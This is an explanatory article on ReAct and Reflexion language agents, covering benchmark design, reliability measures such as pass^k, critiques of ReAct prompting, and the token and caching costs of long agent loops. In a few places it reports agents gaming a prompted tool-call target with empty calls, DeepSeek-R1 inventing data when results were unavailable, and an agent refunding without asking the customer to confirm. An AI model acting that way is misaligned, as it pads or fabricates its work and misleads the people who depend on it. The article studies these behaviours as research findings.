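# ReAct and Reflexion language agents: planning while acting, learning from failed attempts, and what both cost in tokens

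## What a language agent is and how its cost and reliability are measured

A language agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a change to a file. A program carries out the action, and the model reads the result and chooses again. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or the program stops it. ReAct and Reflexion are two early methods for building such agents. In ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model writes out its reasoning between actions. In Reflexion, which followed in 2023, the model writes a short lesson after a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. Both methods work by adding text, which raises the cost because providers charge for text.

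### The loop

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. It works in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. It reads the tokens so far, produces the next one, adds it to the text and repeats. Providers usually charge most for output tokens, which the model writes, and less for input tokens, which it reads. They charge even less for cached tokens, which the model reads again after the provider has stored the earlier processing.

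The model retains nothing between calls, so anything that should affect its next step must be in the context. The context is all the text the model receives at that step, including the instructions, the task and the record of what has happened so far. The model can only write text, so to act it writes a tool call, a line in an agreed format that names a function and its inputs. The program around the model, called the scaffold, recognises the line, runs the function and adds the result to the context.

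Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, give an example from a simulated airline. A customer wants to change a flight. The agent calls a function that looks up the reservation, and the result shows a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier. The airline's rules, which are in the agent's context, forbid changes to basic economy tickets but allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking. So the agent declines the change and offers to cancel and rebook. The customer accepts only the cancellation, the agent calls the function that cancels the reservation, and the database returns the new status.

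In the ReAct paper's notation, an agent at step t receives an observation o_t from the environment and takes an action a_t. Its context is the whole history, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t), and its policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible next action given that history. The context grows with every step, so the model has more to read, and providers charge for all of it. Because the policy is probabilistic, the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

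### Reasoning before the answer

Both methods build on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models with eight worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt lacked reasoning. When they included it, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On a set of school mathematics problems, the technique more than doubled the largest models' scores but didn't help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

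Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens help simply by giving the model more computation before it answers. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. It did no better when the reasoning came after the answer. For those models, at least, the gain depended on what the tokens contained and on whether they came before the answer. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, without any worked examples in the prompt, so much of what the prompt once had to supply is now built in.

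### The test sets

Researchers have evaluated ReAct, Reflexion and their successors on a fairly small number of test sets. To interpret the scores, a reader needs to know what the tasks are and what counts as success.

HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For example, one question is about the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the rock band's album "Apple" came out. One article identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and another names his earlier band, Malfunkshun. FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) consists of 185,445 claims to label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. In the ReAct experiments, the model got only the question or claim and had to search for the articles itself. GSM8K, on which chain-of-thought prompting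 did so well, needs no searching. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected its 8,500 school mathematics problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.

Other test sets put the agent in a simulated world. ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), is a text game of household chores, such as heating an object and putting it in its place. Its standard test has 134 tasks in rooms that are not in the training data. WebShop, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is an imitation online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. A purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement in the request, and human experts succeeded 59% of the time. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as mail and payments, and automatic tests check the final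 state of the apps.

The remaining two sets are about programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that each ask for one short function. An answer is correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, small programs that run the function and compare its results with the right ones. Each problem has an average of 7.7 unit tests. In SWE-bench, the agent gets the code of a real software project and an issue that someone reported on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and has to fix the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 such tasks that human developers screened for clarity and fair tests.

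### One success and eight in a row

The usual score on all these sets is pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists SWE-bench among several well-known benchmarks that report single-run success rates and no results from repeated runs. A single-run rate is a reasonable measure of what a model can do, but a company that wants an agent to handle the same kind of refund ten thousand times needs to know how consistently it succeeds. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, call the first property capability and the second reliability.

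The τ-bench paper introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure reliability. It is the chance that all of k separate attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks, so it never rises as k increases. The older measure pass@k, which comes from research on code, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it never falls as k increases. The two are equal when k = 1. The notations are easy to mix up, and doing so greatly changes what a figure means. For example, Khanal and colleagues print τ-bench's figure for eight successes in a row as "pass@8", which would mean at least one success in eight attempts.

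To estimate either measure, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, s. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(s, k) / C(n, k), the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k). An agent that succeeds in three runs out of four has an estimated pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%. Squaring its success rate would give 56%, which is too high because this shortcut is biased when there are few runs.

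τ-bench suits this kind of measurement because a second language model plays the customer and words the same request a little differently each time. There are 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 at the airline. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's replies contain the required information. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, an agent succeeded on about 61% of single attempts in the shop. Its pass^8 was about 25%.

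That drop is steep, but it would be much steeper if the agent had the same 61% chance on every task. It would then pass eight independent attempts in a row with probability 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured figure is more than ten times as high because success rates differ between tasks. Pass^8 averages the eighth power of each task's success rate, so a task the agent always solves contributes a full 100%. For example, a hypothetical agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved each of the others 48% of the time would match both measured numbers, with a pass@1 of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. An agent that always solved 61% of the tasks and never solved the rest would have a pass^8 of 61%. GPT-4o was between these two extremes of 2% and 61%, because its failures clustered on certain tasks, but on many tasks the outcome varied from run to run.

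Clustering could also come from faulty tasks that no agent can pass. Yao and colleagues guarded against this in the shop by running every task more than 40 times with another model and inspecting the tasks it rarely or never passed. Their scoring can also pass an agent that breaks the rules, for example by issuing a refund without first asking the customer to confirm.

Newer models score higher but show the same kind of gap. *E-Bench* (July 2026) tests agents on changes to live software products and gives no partial credit. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded on 73.8% of attempts. It solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three tries and 58.8% all three times. If every task had the same 73.8% chance of success on each try, those figures would have been about 98% and 40%. The model solved nearly 29% of the tasks in some tries but not others, and failed about 12% every time.

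These groups matter when deciding whether to pay for another attempt. A retry has a decent chance on a task that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, but it mostly wastes tokens on a task where the agent's chance is close to zero. An early example comes from 2021, when Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had offered the same 28.8% chance, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them, but nearly a third remained unsolved.

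### Tokens per task and tokens per correct answer

The simplest measure of cost is tokens per task, which is the number of tokens the model reads and writes divided by the number of tasks attempted. An agent can score well on this measure by giving up early. Tokens per correct answer divides the same total by the number of tasks solved, so tokens used on failed tasks raise the cost of each correct answer. A ReAct agent that Simhadri tested on HotpotQA in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (2026) used 9,162 tokens per task and answered 38.3% of the questions correctly, or about 24,000 tokens per correct answer. A hypothetical agent that used only 5,000 tokens per task but answered 20% correctly would use more tokens per correct answer, at 25,000.

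Tokens per correct answer has several limitations as a measure. An agent that solves only the easiest tenth of the tasks, using few tokens, will score well on it, so the success rate should be reported alongside it. It also counts all tokens equally, although providers charge more for some than for others, and it ignores the harm a wrong answer can do. Its most serious practical limitation is that someone has to know which answers are correct. A test set has an answer key, but a user without one pays for every answer and can't tell which to keep.

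Some benchmarks now report resource use alongside accuracy. *Beyond Task Success* (November 2026) gives every model the same tools on 191 long tasks and records both, as well as how many of the agent's tool calls contributed to the evidence the task required. The average number of tokens per correct answer can still hide how many tokens an improvement takes. If a round of checking doubled the HotpotQA agent's tokens and raised its success rate to 50%, the average would rise from 24,000 tokens per correct answer to about 37,000. But each additional correct answer would take about 78,000 tokens, because the checking would add 9,162 tokens to every task and gain fewer than twelve correct answers per hundred tasks.

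Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable a correct answer is and how much harm a wrong one does. It also depends on whether the agent still succeeds when it repeats a task, since a higher pass@1 can come from tasks that it now solves every time or from tasks that it now solves half the time. For ReAct, Reflexion and the methods that followed them, the question is when extra tokens for reasoning, checking or retrying improve reliability enough to justify their price.

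## ReAct: reasoning written between actions, and whether the reasoning is what helps

ReAct lets the model write a piece of reasoning instead of acting. An agent normally chooses each action from a set A, such as the searches it can run or the buttons it can click. Yao and colleagues, who introduced ReAct, enlarged this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. A choice from L is called a thought. Unlike an action from A, a thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It only extends the context from c_t to c_(t+1) = (c_t, â_t), where â_t is the thought.

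Adding a thought to the context can still change what the agent does next, because the policy selects actions based on the context. Suppose the right search depends on a name in the second observation and on a plan from the start of the task. A thought lets the model write down the name and what it still needs to find out, then choose the search from that line instead of working it out from the whole record in one step. Thoughts can also break a goal into steps, bring in common knowledge, keep track of progress, or change the plan when something goes wrong.

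Because L is unlimited, an agent could hardly learn by trial and error which thoughts are worth writing. Yao and colleagues instead used Google's PaLM-540B, which was already good with language, without training it further. Their prompt contained a few tasks that people had solved by hand, writing their thoughts between the actions. PaLM then worked through a new task in the same format, with the scaffold supplying the observations, until it submitted an answer or reached a step limit.

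### One question in five steps

For HotpotQA and FEVER, the agent had three actions. Search returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article with a given title, or five similar titles if there was no such article. Lookup returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, like the find function in a browser. Finish submitted the answer. The tools were deliberately weak so that the model would have to find the right page by reasoning.

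One of the six worked examples in the HotpotQA prompt asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. In the example, which a person wrote, the first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. The first search returns only a general description of the orogeny. The second thought is that this description doesn't mention the eastern sector, so the second action is to look up that phrase on the page. The observation is that the sector extends into the High Plains.

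The third thought is to find the elevation of the High Plains next. Searching for that name only partly works, because it refers to two different regions. The writer's fourth thought is to try "High Plains (United States)" instead, and this search returns a sentence that gives the elevation as around 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The fifth thought states the answer, and the fifth action submits it.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues made an acting-only prompt, called Act, by deleting the thoughts and keeping the five actions and their observations. So the thoughts in this example add no facts that are missing from the actions and observations. If they help, they do so by putting the relevant fact next to the decision that depends on it.

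PaLM's own attempts followed the same pattern. One question asked which president a US Navy admiral who had worked with the author David Chanoff served under as ambassador to the United Kingdom. The agent searched for Chanoff, then for the admiral, William J. Crowe, and correctly answered Bill Clinton.

In these examples there is a thought before every action. Household tasks in ALFWorld can take more than 50 actions, many of them routine, so the examples for those tasks had only occasional thoughts, and the model decided when to write one. When asked to put a clean knife on a countertop, the agent started with two thoughts, one planning to find a knife, clean it at the sink and put it down, and the other listing places where knives are likely to be. It then visited eleven places without writing another thought. After finding the knife, it wrote three more short thoughts, each naming the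 next subgoal, and finished after 16 actions and five thoughts.

The acting-only agent found the same knife sooner but tried to clean it before going to the sink, and the game responded that nothing happened. The agent wandered between countertops and repeated the same failing commands until the attempt ended. Yao and colleagues argue that a thought would have recorded that the agent had the knife and needed to go to the sink next.

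### The results with PaLM-540B

ReAct's first results were mixed. On HotpotQA it answered 27.4% of questions correctly, slightly less than chain-of-thought prompting, which scored 29.4% without looking anything up. A prompt with neither reasoning nor tools scored 28.7%. On FEVER, where a single detail can decide whether a claim is true, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought 56.3%. ReAct beat the acting-only prompt on both sets, but by only about two percentage points.

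The gains were much larger on tasks that require many actions. In ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues tried six versions of each prompt. The best ReAct version solved 71% of the tasks, and the best acting-only version solved 45%. The 71% is the best of six results, so the ReAct average of 57% is a fairer estimate of what a new prompt would achieve. Even the worst ReAct version, at 48%, beat the best acting-only version. An earlier agent, BUTLER, solved 37% after training on 100,000 expert attempts for each type of task.

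On WebShop, ReAct made a successful purchase in 40.0% of attempts and the acting-only agent in 30.1%. One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The acting-only agent bought the first result, a strawberry-banana product at $85. The ReAct agent wrote a thought comparing the first three results, opened a different one and found the right flavour and pack size among its options.

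To see why ReAct did no better than chain-of-thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 attempts, 50 successes and 50 failures for each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's. In one frequent type of reasoning error, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The team suspected this happened partly because the model always took the most probable next token. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful. In most of the rest, the answer was right but worded differently from the answer key.

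ReAct sometimes invented facts, though none appeared among its failures. About 6% of its correct answers rested on made-up facts or faulty reasoning, compared with 14% for chain-of-thought. In one case, the agent was asked which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. It found an article about a district of Venice and nothing on About Time. It then treated About Time as a 2013 film and answered San Marco, which happened to match the answer key.

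Since the two methods failed in different ways, Yao and colleagues combined them in two ways. In the first, the agent started with ReAct. If it had no answer after seven steps, it wrote 21 chains of thought and took the most common answer. This scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, the best result of any prompt they tried. In the second, the agent started with the chains of thought and switched to ReAct if no answer won at least half of the votes. This scored 64.6% on FEVER, the best result on that benchmark.

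### What happens when the examples change

The household results became the main evidence that writing thoughts between actions helps agents plan. But the agents' prompts also included two worked examples of the same kind of task. An agent told to clean a knife had an example of cleaning a lettuce in its prompt, so it may have succeeded mainly by copying.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this explanation. They kept ReAct's code and the ALFWorld tasks and changed only the examples, using newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, extended the study with acting-only runs, more models and WebShop. The percentages of household tasks solved in the extended study were:

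| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced with a placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One example of another kind of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
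| Both examples of another kind of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

With the thoughts moved to the start, the agent wrote a general plan before acting. The three OpenAI models did better this way than with thoughts spread through the task. The placebo was a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step, with nothing about the task itself. The OpenAI models did about as well with it as with real thoughts, or not much worse.

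Some changes helped even though they gave no advice about what to do next. When the team put two invalid commands into the examples, along with the game's reply that nothing happened, GPT-4's score rose from 26.7% to 60%. The models also often failed to act on what they had written. The first action after a thought was invalid in 40% of cases for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The similarity of the examples to the task had the largest effect. When both examples came from another kind of task, every model's success rate fell below 7%, although the game worked the same way and the tasks share most of their actions. In another test, the examples given to GPT-3.5 Instruct showed how to put one object somewhere, but the task was to put two objects there, and its success rate dropped from 52% to 9%. The critics conclude that the models were retrieving and adapting the examples, and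 that ReAct depends on someone supplying examples that closely fit each task.

### What the critique leaves standing

Many of the differences in the table could be chance, because the samples are small. The GPT-3.5 models attempted 134 tasks, but GPT-4 and Claude attempted only 60. As a rough guide, two prompts need to differ by about 12 percentage points on 134 tasks, or 18 on 60, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By that standard, moving the thoughts to the start clearly helped only GPT-3.5 Turbo, and swapping one of the two examples clearly hurt only GPT-3.5 Instruct. The collapse with two mismatched examples is far too large to be chance.

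In the placebo test, replacing Claude's real thoughts with the stock phrase cut its success rate from 56.6% to 30%, a drop that is also hard to explain by chance. This result counts against the critique because the content of the thoughts mattered, at least for Claude.

The 2022 experiments suggest the same for PaLM. One used prompts with more thoughts than ReAct's, but the thoughts only restated the goal and the current subgoal. They left out when a subgoal was complete, what came next and where an object was likely to be. The best of these prompts solved 53% of the household tasks, 18 percentage points fewer than the best ReAct prompt. In another demonstration, a person edited two thoughts in a failing attempt, deleting an invented sentence from one and adding hints to the other. The agent then changed its actions and finished the task. This is a single case, but it shows that a thought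 can affect the actions that follow.

Yao and colleagues could also reply that example similarity can't explain why ReAct beat acting alone in their own tests, since both prompts used the same solved tasks and were meant to differ only in the thoughts. The paper's printed acting-only example for cleaning tasks does still contain one thought, apparently by oversight, but if anything that should have helped the acting-only agent. Good examples may be necessary for success without being the whole reason for it. Verma and colleagues also found that when both examples came from another task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score with all thoughts at the start of the prompt fell from 46.6% to 10.4%, so this weakness isn't limited to thoughts written between actions.

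But the same comparison came out differently with newer models. GPT-4 solved 70% of the tasks with no thoughts in its examples and 26.7% with them, a difference well beyond chance. Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence that ReAct's benefit doesn't carry over to newer models. The limit of 100 tokens per output, which they kept from ReAct, may also have contributed, since it could cut off a thought that lists every place to look but would rarely affect a bare command. GPT-3.5 Instruct did a little better with thoughts in the extended study, but in the preprint its ReAct score was 44.7%, practically the same as its score without thoughts.

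Fine-tuning makes it possible to test whether thoughts help when the prompt contains no examples. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 successful HotpotQA attempts and trained smaller versions of PaLM to reproduce them from the question alone. ReAct was the worst of four methods when these models were only prompted, but the best after training, ahead of acting alone. The trained ReAct model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) beat every prompted version with 62 billion. Similarity still plays some part, because the training and test questions come from the same collection, but in this experiment thoughts helped models that had no examples in the prompt to copy.

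Household tasks also suit planning everything in advance. The steps for cleaning a knife are the same wherever the knife turns up, and nothing in the room changes unless the agent changes it. In the Colorado example, by contrast, the third search depended on a name that appeared only in the second observation. The critics' results provide little evidence about tasks of this kind. They did rerun WebShop, but every model scored below 9% with every prompt, compared with ReAct's 40% in 2022. Those scores are too low to distinguish good prompts from bad ones. GPT-4 scored 4% with ReAct and 8% with actions alone, a difference of two purchases out of 50.

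So the 2022 explanation was too simple. ReAct agents needed examples that closely matched the task, and for household tasks there is no good evidence that thoughts have to come between the actions. The content of the thoughts helped PaLM and Claude 3 Opus but had little visible effect on the GPT models.

### Prompted thoughts in models trained to reason

Developers now train models to call tools as well as to reason. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) examined this change by running ordinary and reasoning models in the same ReAct loop. They used 55 tasks each from ALFWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA, as well as tests of planning and tool use.

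Without the worked examples, the ordinary model GPT-4o fell from 89% to 5% on the household tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 84% to 64%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run in thinking mode, fell from 89% to 71%. Some of this loss probably occurred because the models hadn't seen the game's command format, but the reasoning models depended much less on the examples. On HotpotQA, removing the examples changed no model's score by more than six points.

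Reasoning models did best where the task was to work out a plan. In one planning test, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced correct plans for more than 90% of the problems, while the three ordinary models did so for between 20% and 60%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, had the best score on the household tasks, 95%, and GPT-4o had the best on WebShop. These models differ in much more than their reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test by switching thinking on and off in the same model. On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a ReAct agent scored 58.4% with thinking and 48.0% without.

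Trained reasoning can therefore help a ReAct agent. A separate question is whether the prompt should still ask for thoughts. Zhou and colleagues ran four models with and without the written thoughts on the 165 tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA. The two reasoning models could presumably still reason in their own way when the prompt asked only for actions. The numbers of tasks solved were:

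| Model | With prompted thoughts | Actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (ordinary) | 100 | 102 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ordinary) | 108 | 112 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 113 | 105 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 108 | 125 |

Prompted thoughts brought no overall gain for three of the four models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better without them on all three sets. The effect varied by task, however. With thoughts, the two ordinary models solved four and six more household tasks, but four and nine fewer shopping tasks. This fits the 2022 finding that thoughts help an agent keep track of its progress through a long chore. With only 55 tasks per set, none of these differences is conclusive on its own.

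By 2026, agents were usually instructed to write thoughts rather than shown examples of them. *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in games, inserts this instruction before every turn. The agent must write what it observed, its hypothesis and its reason for the next action before calling a tool.

Rewording such requests may change little for a weaker model. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to make Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, reason more efficiently. With an ordinary ReAct loop, it succeeded on 15.6% of their WebShop tasks and 46.2% of their AppWorld tasks. With an optional "think" tool that it could call to reason, the rates were 14.0% and 43.6%. With a version of ReAct that used sparser thoughts, they were 16.4% and 45.5%.

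### When thinking takes the place of looking

ReAct alternates reasoning with observations to keep the reasoning tied to facts. Reasoning models can undo this by continuing to think when they should stop and get an observation. Zhou and colleagues found that these models often wrote out several future actions and imagined the observations too. On a test of filling in the details of tool calls correctly, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two of the non-reasoning models scored between 86% and 89%. DeepSeek-R1 tended to make up data when real results were unavailable.

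*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three cases in which a model failed with thinking and did better without it. In one, the model worked through a calculation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, although without thinking it had correctly used a tool for running code. In another, it worded its search to confirm what it already believed about part of the problem. In the third, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching. A single action would have corrected each mistake. These cases don't establish how often thinking does harm.

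*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that agents that think for too long start to assume things about their environment instead of checking them. The researchers found no prompt that balanced thinking and acting across model families. Setting a target such as 50 or more tool calls helped Claude models, but Gemini and Grok models given the same prompt often made empty tool calls until they reached the number.

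*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes the coding agent OpenDev, reports the opposite problem, that models with access to tools tend to act quickly instead of thinking deeply. OpenDev's scaffold can therefore make two model calls per step. The first gets a copy of the conversation but no tools, so the model can only think. The second chooses the action. This separates the reasoning and action that ReAct put into a single turn, and it adds a model call to each step.

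Training can also push a model towards thinking without acting. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) tracks a model of images and text through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour similar to that in successful attempts more likely. The model made eight attempts at each question, and in each it could use a tool or answer directly. It used tools in about 27% of attempts at the start, and the share stayed between 20% and 35% throughout training.

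The scoring method explains why the share didn't grow. It rewards an attempt for doing better than the average of its group of eight. Often, all the tool-using attempts at a question failed. If some of the other attempts succeeded, the tool-using ones scored below average, and training discouraged the tool calls. If all eight failed, every attempt scored exactly average and the model learned nothing from them. The model therefore had little chance to become good at using tools, even on questions where a well-chosen call would have helped.

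### Finding the thoughts that matter

The experiments so far compare whole prompts or whole modes, so they can't show which thoughts made a difference. Cheng and colleagues tested thoughts one at a time. They took successful attempts in which the model had reasoned before every action, and deleted all the reasoning after a certain step while keeping the actions and observations. Then they asked the model for the next action four times and counted how often it chose the original one. Some thoughts supported only the action right after them, while others were enough for the model to continue correctly for several steps without writing new ones.

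Generating new actions for every possible deletion is expensive, so the team looked for a cheaper signal. If an original action a\* consists of M tokens, its average log-likelihood in a context h is

ℓ(a\* | h) = (1/M) · Σ log π(a\*_m | h, a\*_1, …, a\*_(m−1)),

where the sum runs over the M tokens. A high value means that the model finds the action likely in that context. The drop in ℓ after a deletion closely tracked how often the model could still recover the action. Calculating it requires no new text, because the model only has to score an action that already exists.

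Starting from the second step of an attempt, the procedure deletes each thought in turn and measures the drop in ℓ for that step's action and for every later action. If no drop exceeds a set threshold, the procedure leaves the thought out and runs the next test on the shortened record. Otherwise it restores the thought. The remaining set of thoughts still makes all the original actions likely.

This test shows that the model can manage without the text of a thought later on, but not that the thought was useless when the model wrote it. The deleted thought may have shaped the actions that came after it, and those actions are still in the record. The practical check is whether an agent can learn to skip such thoughts and still succeed.

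Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shortened attempts, then used reinforcement learning to discourage unnecessary reasoning. Compared with the same model after standard versions of both kinds of training, it succeeded about as often but used 32% fewer reasoning tokens on a set of simulated science tasks, 46% fewer on AppWorld, 62% fewer on questions that required searching and 80% fewer on WebShop. A model that reasons before every action can therefore write a lot that its later actions don't need. How much it can safely leave out varies widely by task, and online shopping again needed the least reasoning.

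## Why the token bill grows faster than the number of steps

Each step of a ReAct loop adds a thought, an action and an observation to the context, and the model rereads the whole context at the next step. Doubling the number of steps doubles the number of times the model reads the context and makes the average context about twice as long, so the model reads about four times as many tokens. According to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the same loop underlies current coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

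### Adding up the rereading

Suppose the opening prompt, with its instructions, tool descriptions and task, has P tokens, and each step adds s more. The model reads P tokens at step 1, P + s at step 2, and P + (i − 1)s at step i. Over n steps, it reads

P + (P + s) + … + (P + (n − 1)s) = nP + s·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows with its square, and in a long run it makes up nearly all of the total.

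With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,500 more per step, a 50-step run reads 1.94 million tokens and a 100-step run reads 7.63 million. The context at step 50 is only 75,500 tokens long, but the total is much larger because the model has read each of those tokens about 26 times on average.

*KAIJU* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents, gives ReAct's token use as O(n²k), where n is the number of tool calls and k is the average size of a result. Making the calls in batches of N reduces this to O(n²k/N), because the model rereads the record once per batch instead of once per call. In the example above, making the 50 calls in ten batches of five would cut the tokens read from 1.94 million to about 358,000. But an agent can only batch calls that don't depend on each other's results, and ReAct's main attraction is that each action can depend on the last observation.

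### What caching changes

A language model processes each token by computing intermediate numbers that depend only on that token and the text before it. The provider can store these numbers and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. This works well for an agent's record because each step normally adds text to the end without changing the rest.

Let w be the price of storing a new token and r the price of rereading a stored one, both as multiples of the normal input price. Every token in the record costs w the first time the model reads it and r each time after that. The input for n steps then costs as much as

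w·(P + (n − 1)s) + r·((n − 1)P + s·(n − 1)(n − 2)/2)

tokens at full price. With w = 1.25 and r = 0.1, the 50-step run costs as much as about 281,000 full-price tokens, roughly a seventh of the cost without caching. Storing new text accounts for 94,000 of these and rereading for 186,000, or two thirds. The squared term is still there, multiplied by a tenth.

These multipliers match the current prices of many models. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $12.50 for newly stored ones and $1 for cached ones. Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives the same ratios for most Claude models, but a cached token costs only 0.05 times the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic made the Fable reduction, a 75% cut, when it released Fable 5.1, and Axios expected it to make long-running agents cheaper (*Anthropic releases new models, cost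 structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists input at $8 and cached reads at $0.20, the same ratio as for Fable 5.1.

The table shows what the lower price does to the example. The last two columns give the cost of the input in full-price tokens.

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost with cached reads at 0.1 | Cost with cached reads at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500,000 | 94,000 | 59,000 |
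| 50 | 1,938,000 | 281,000 | 141,000 |
| 100 | 7,625,000 | 936,000 | 375,000 |
| 200 | 30,250,000 | 3,371,000 | 1,124,000 |

Ordinary input tokens cost $10 per million with both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The input for the 50-step run costs $19.38 without caching, $2.81 with Astra's cache and $1.41 with Fable's.

Cheaper cache reads delay the point where rereading makes up most of the input bill. If the opening prompt is short, that point comes after about 2w/r steps, or 25 steps when cached reads cost a tenth of the normal input price and 100 when they cost a fortieth. As runs grow beyond that point, the cost again gets closer to quadrupling each time the number of steps doubles.

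The bill also includes output. If the model writes 300 of the 1,500 tokens in each step, it writes 15,000 over 50 steps. Both companies charge five times the input price for output from these models, so that output costs as much as 75,000 input tokens. Rereading is the largest item if cached reads cost a tenth of the input price, at the equivalent of 186,000 input tokens, but the smallest if they cost a fortieth, at 47,000.

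A long thought also costs more early in a run than late. Suppose the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning at the first of 50 steps. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and cached reads cost a tenth as much, writing the thought and storing it in the cache costs the same as 3,125 uncached input tokens, and rereading it 48 times adds another 2,400. Near the end of the run, the same thought costs little more than the initial 3,125. Training a model to skip unnecessary thoughts, as Cheng and colleagues did, therefore saves input tokens as well as output tokens, provided the scaffold keeps old thoughts in the context.

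These totals can rise because Anthropic's cheaper form of storage lasts only five minutes. If a slow test suite runs longer than that, the next step may have to store the whole context again. At step 50 this would cost 94,000 full-price tokens, as much as all the storage up to then. Storage for an hour costs twice the input price instead of 1.25 times, and using it would raise the input bill for the 50-step run by 20%.

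The price per token can also depend on the length of the context. OpenAI doubles its input and cached prices for long contexts. For GPT-5.5, the higher prices start at 272,000 tokens, a length the agent in the example would reach after about 180 steps. Anthropic charges its normal rates for recent models up to a million tokens of context.

### Where coding agents spend their tokens

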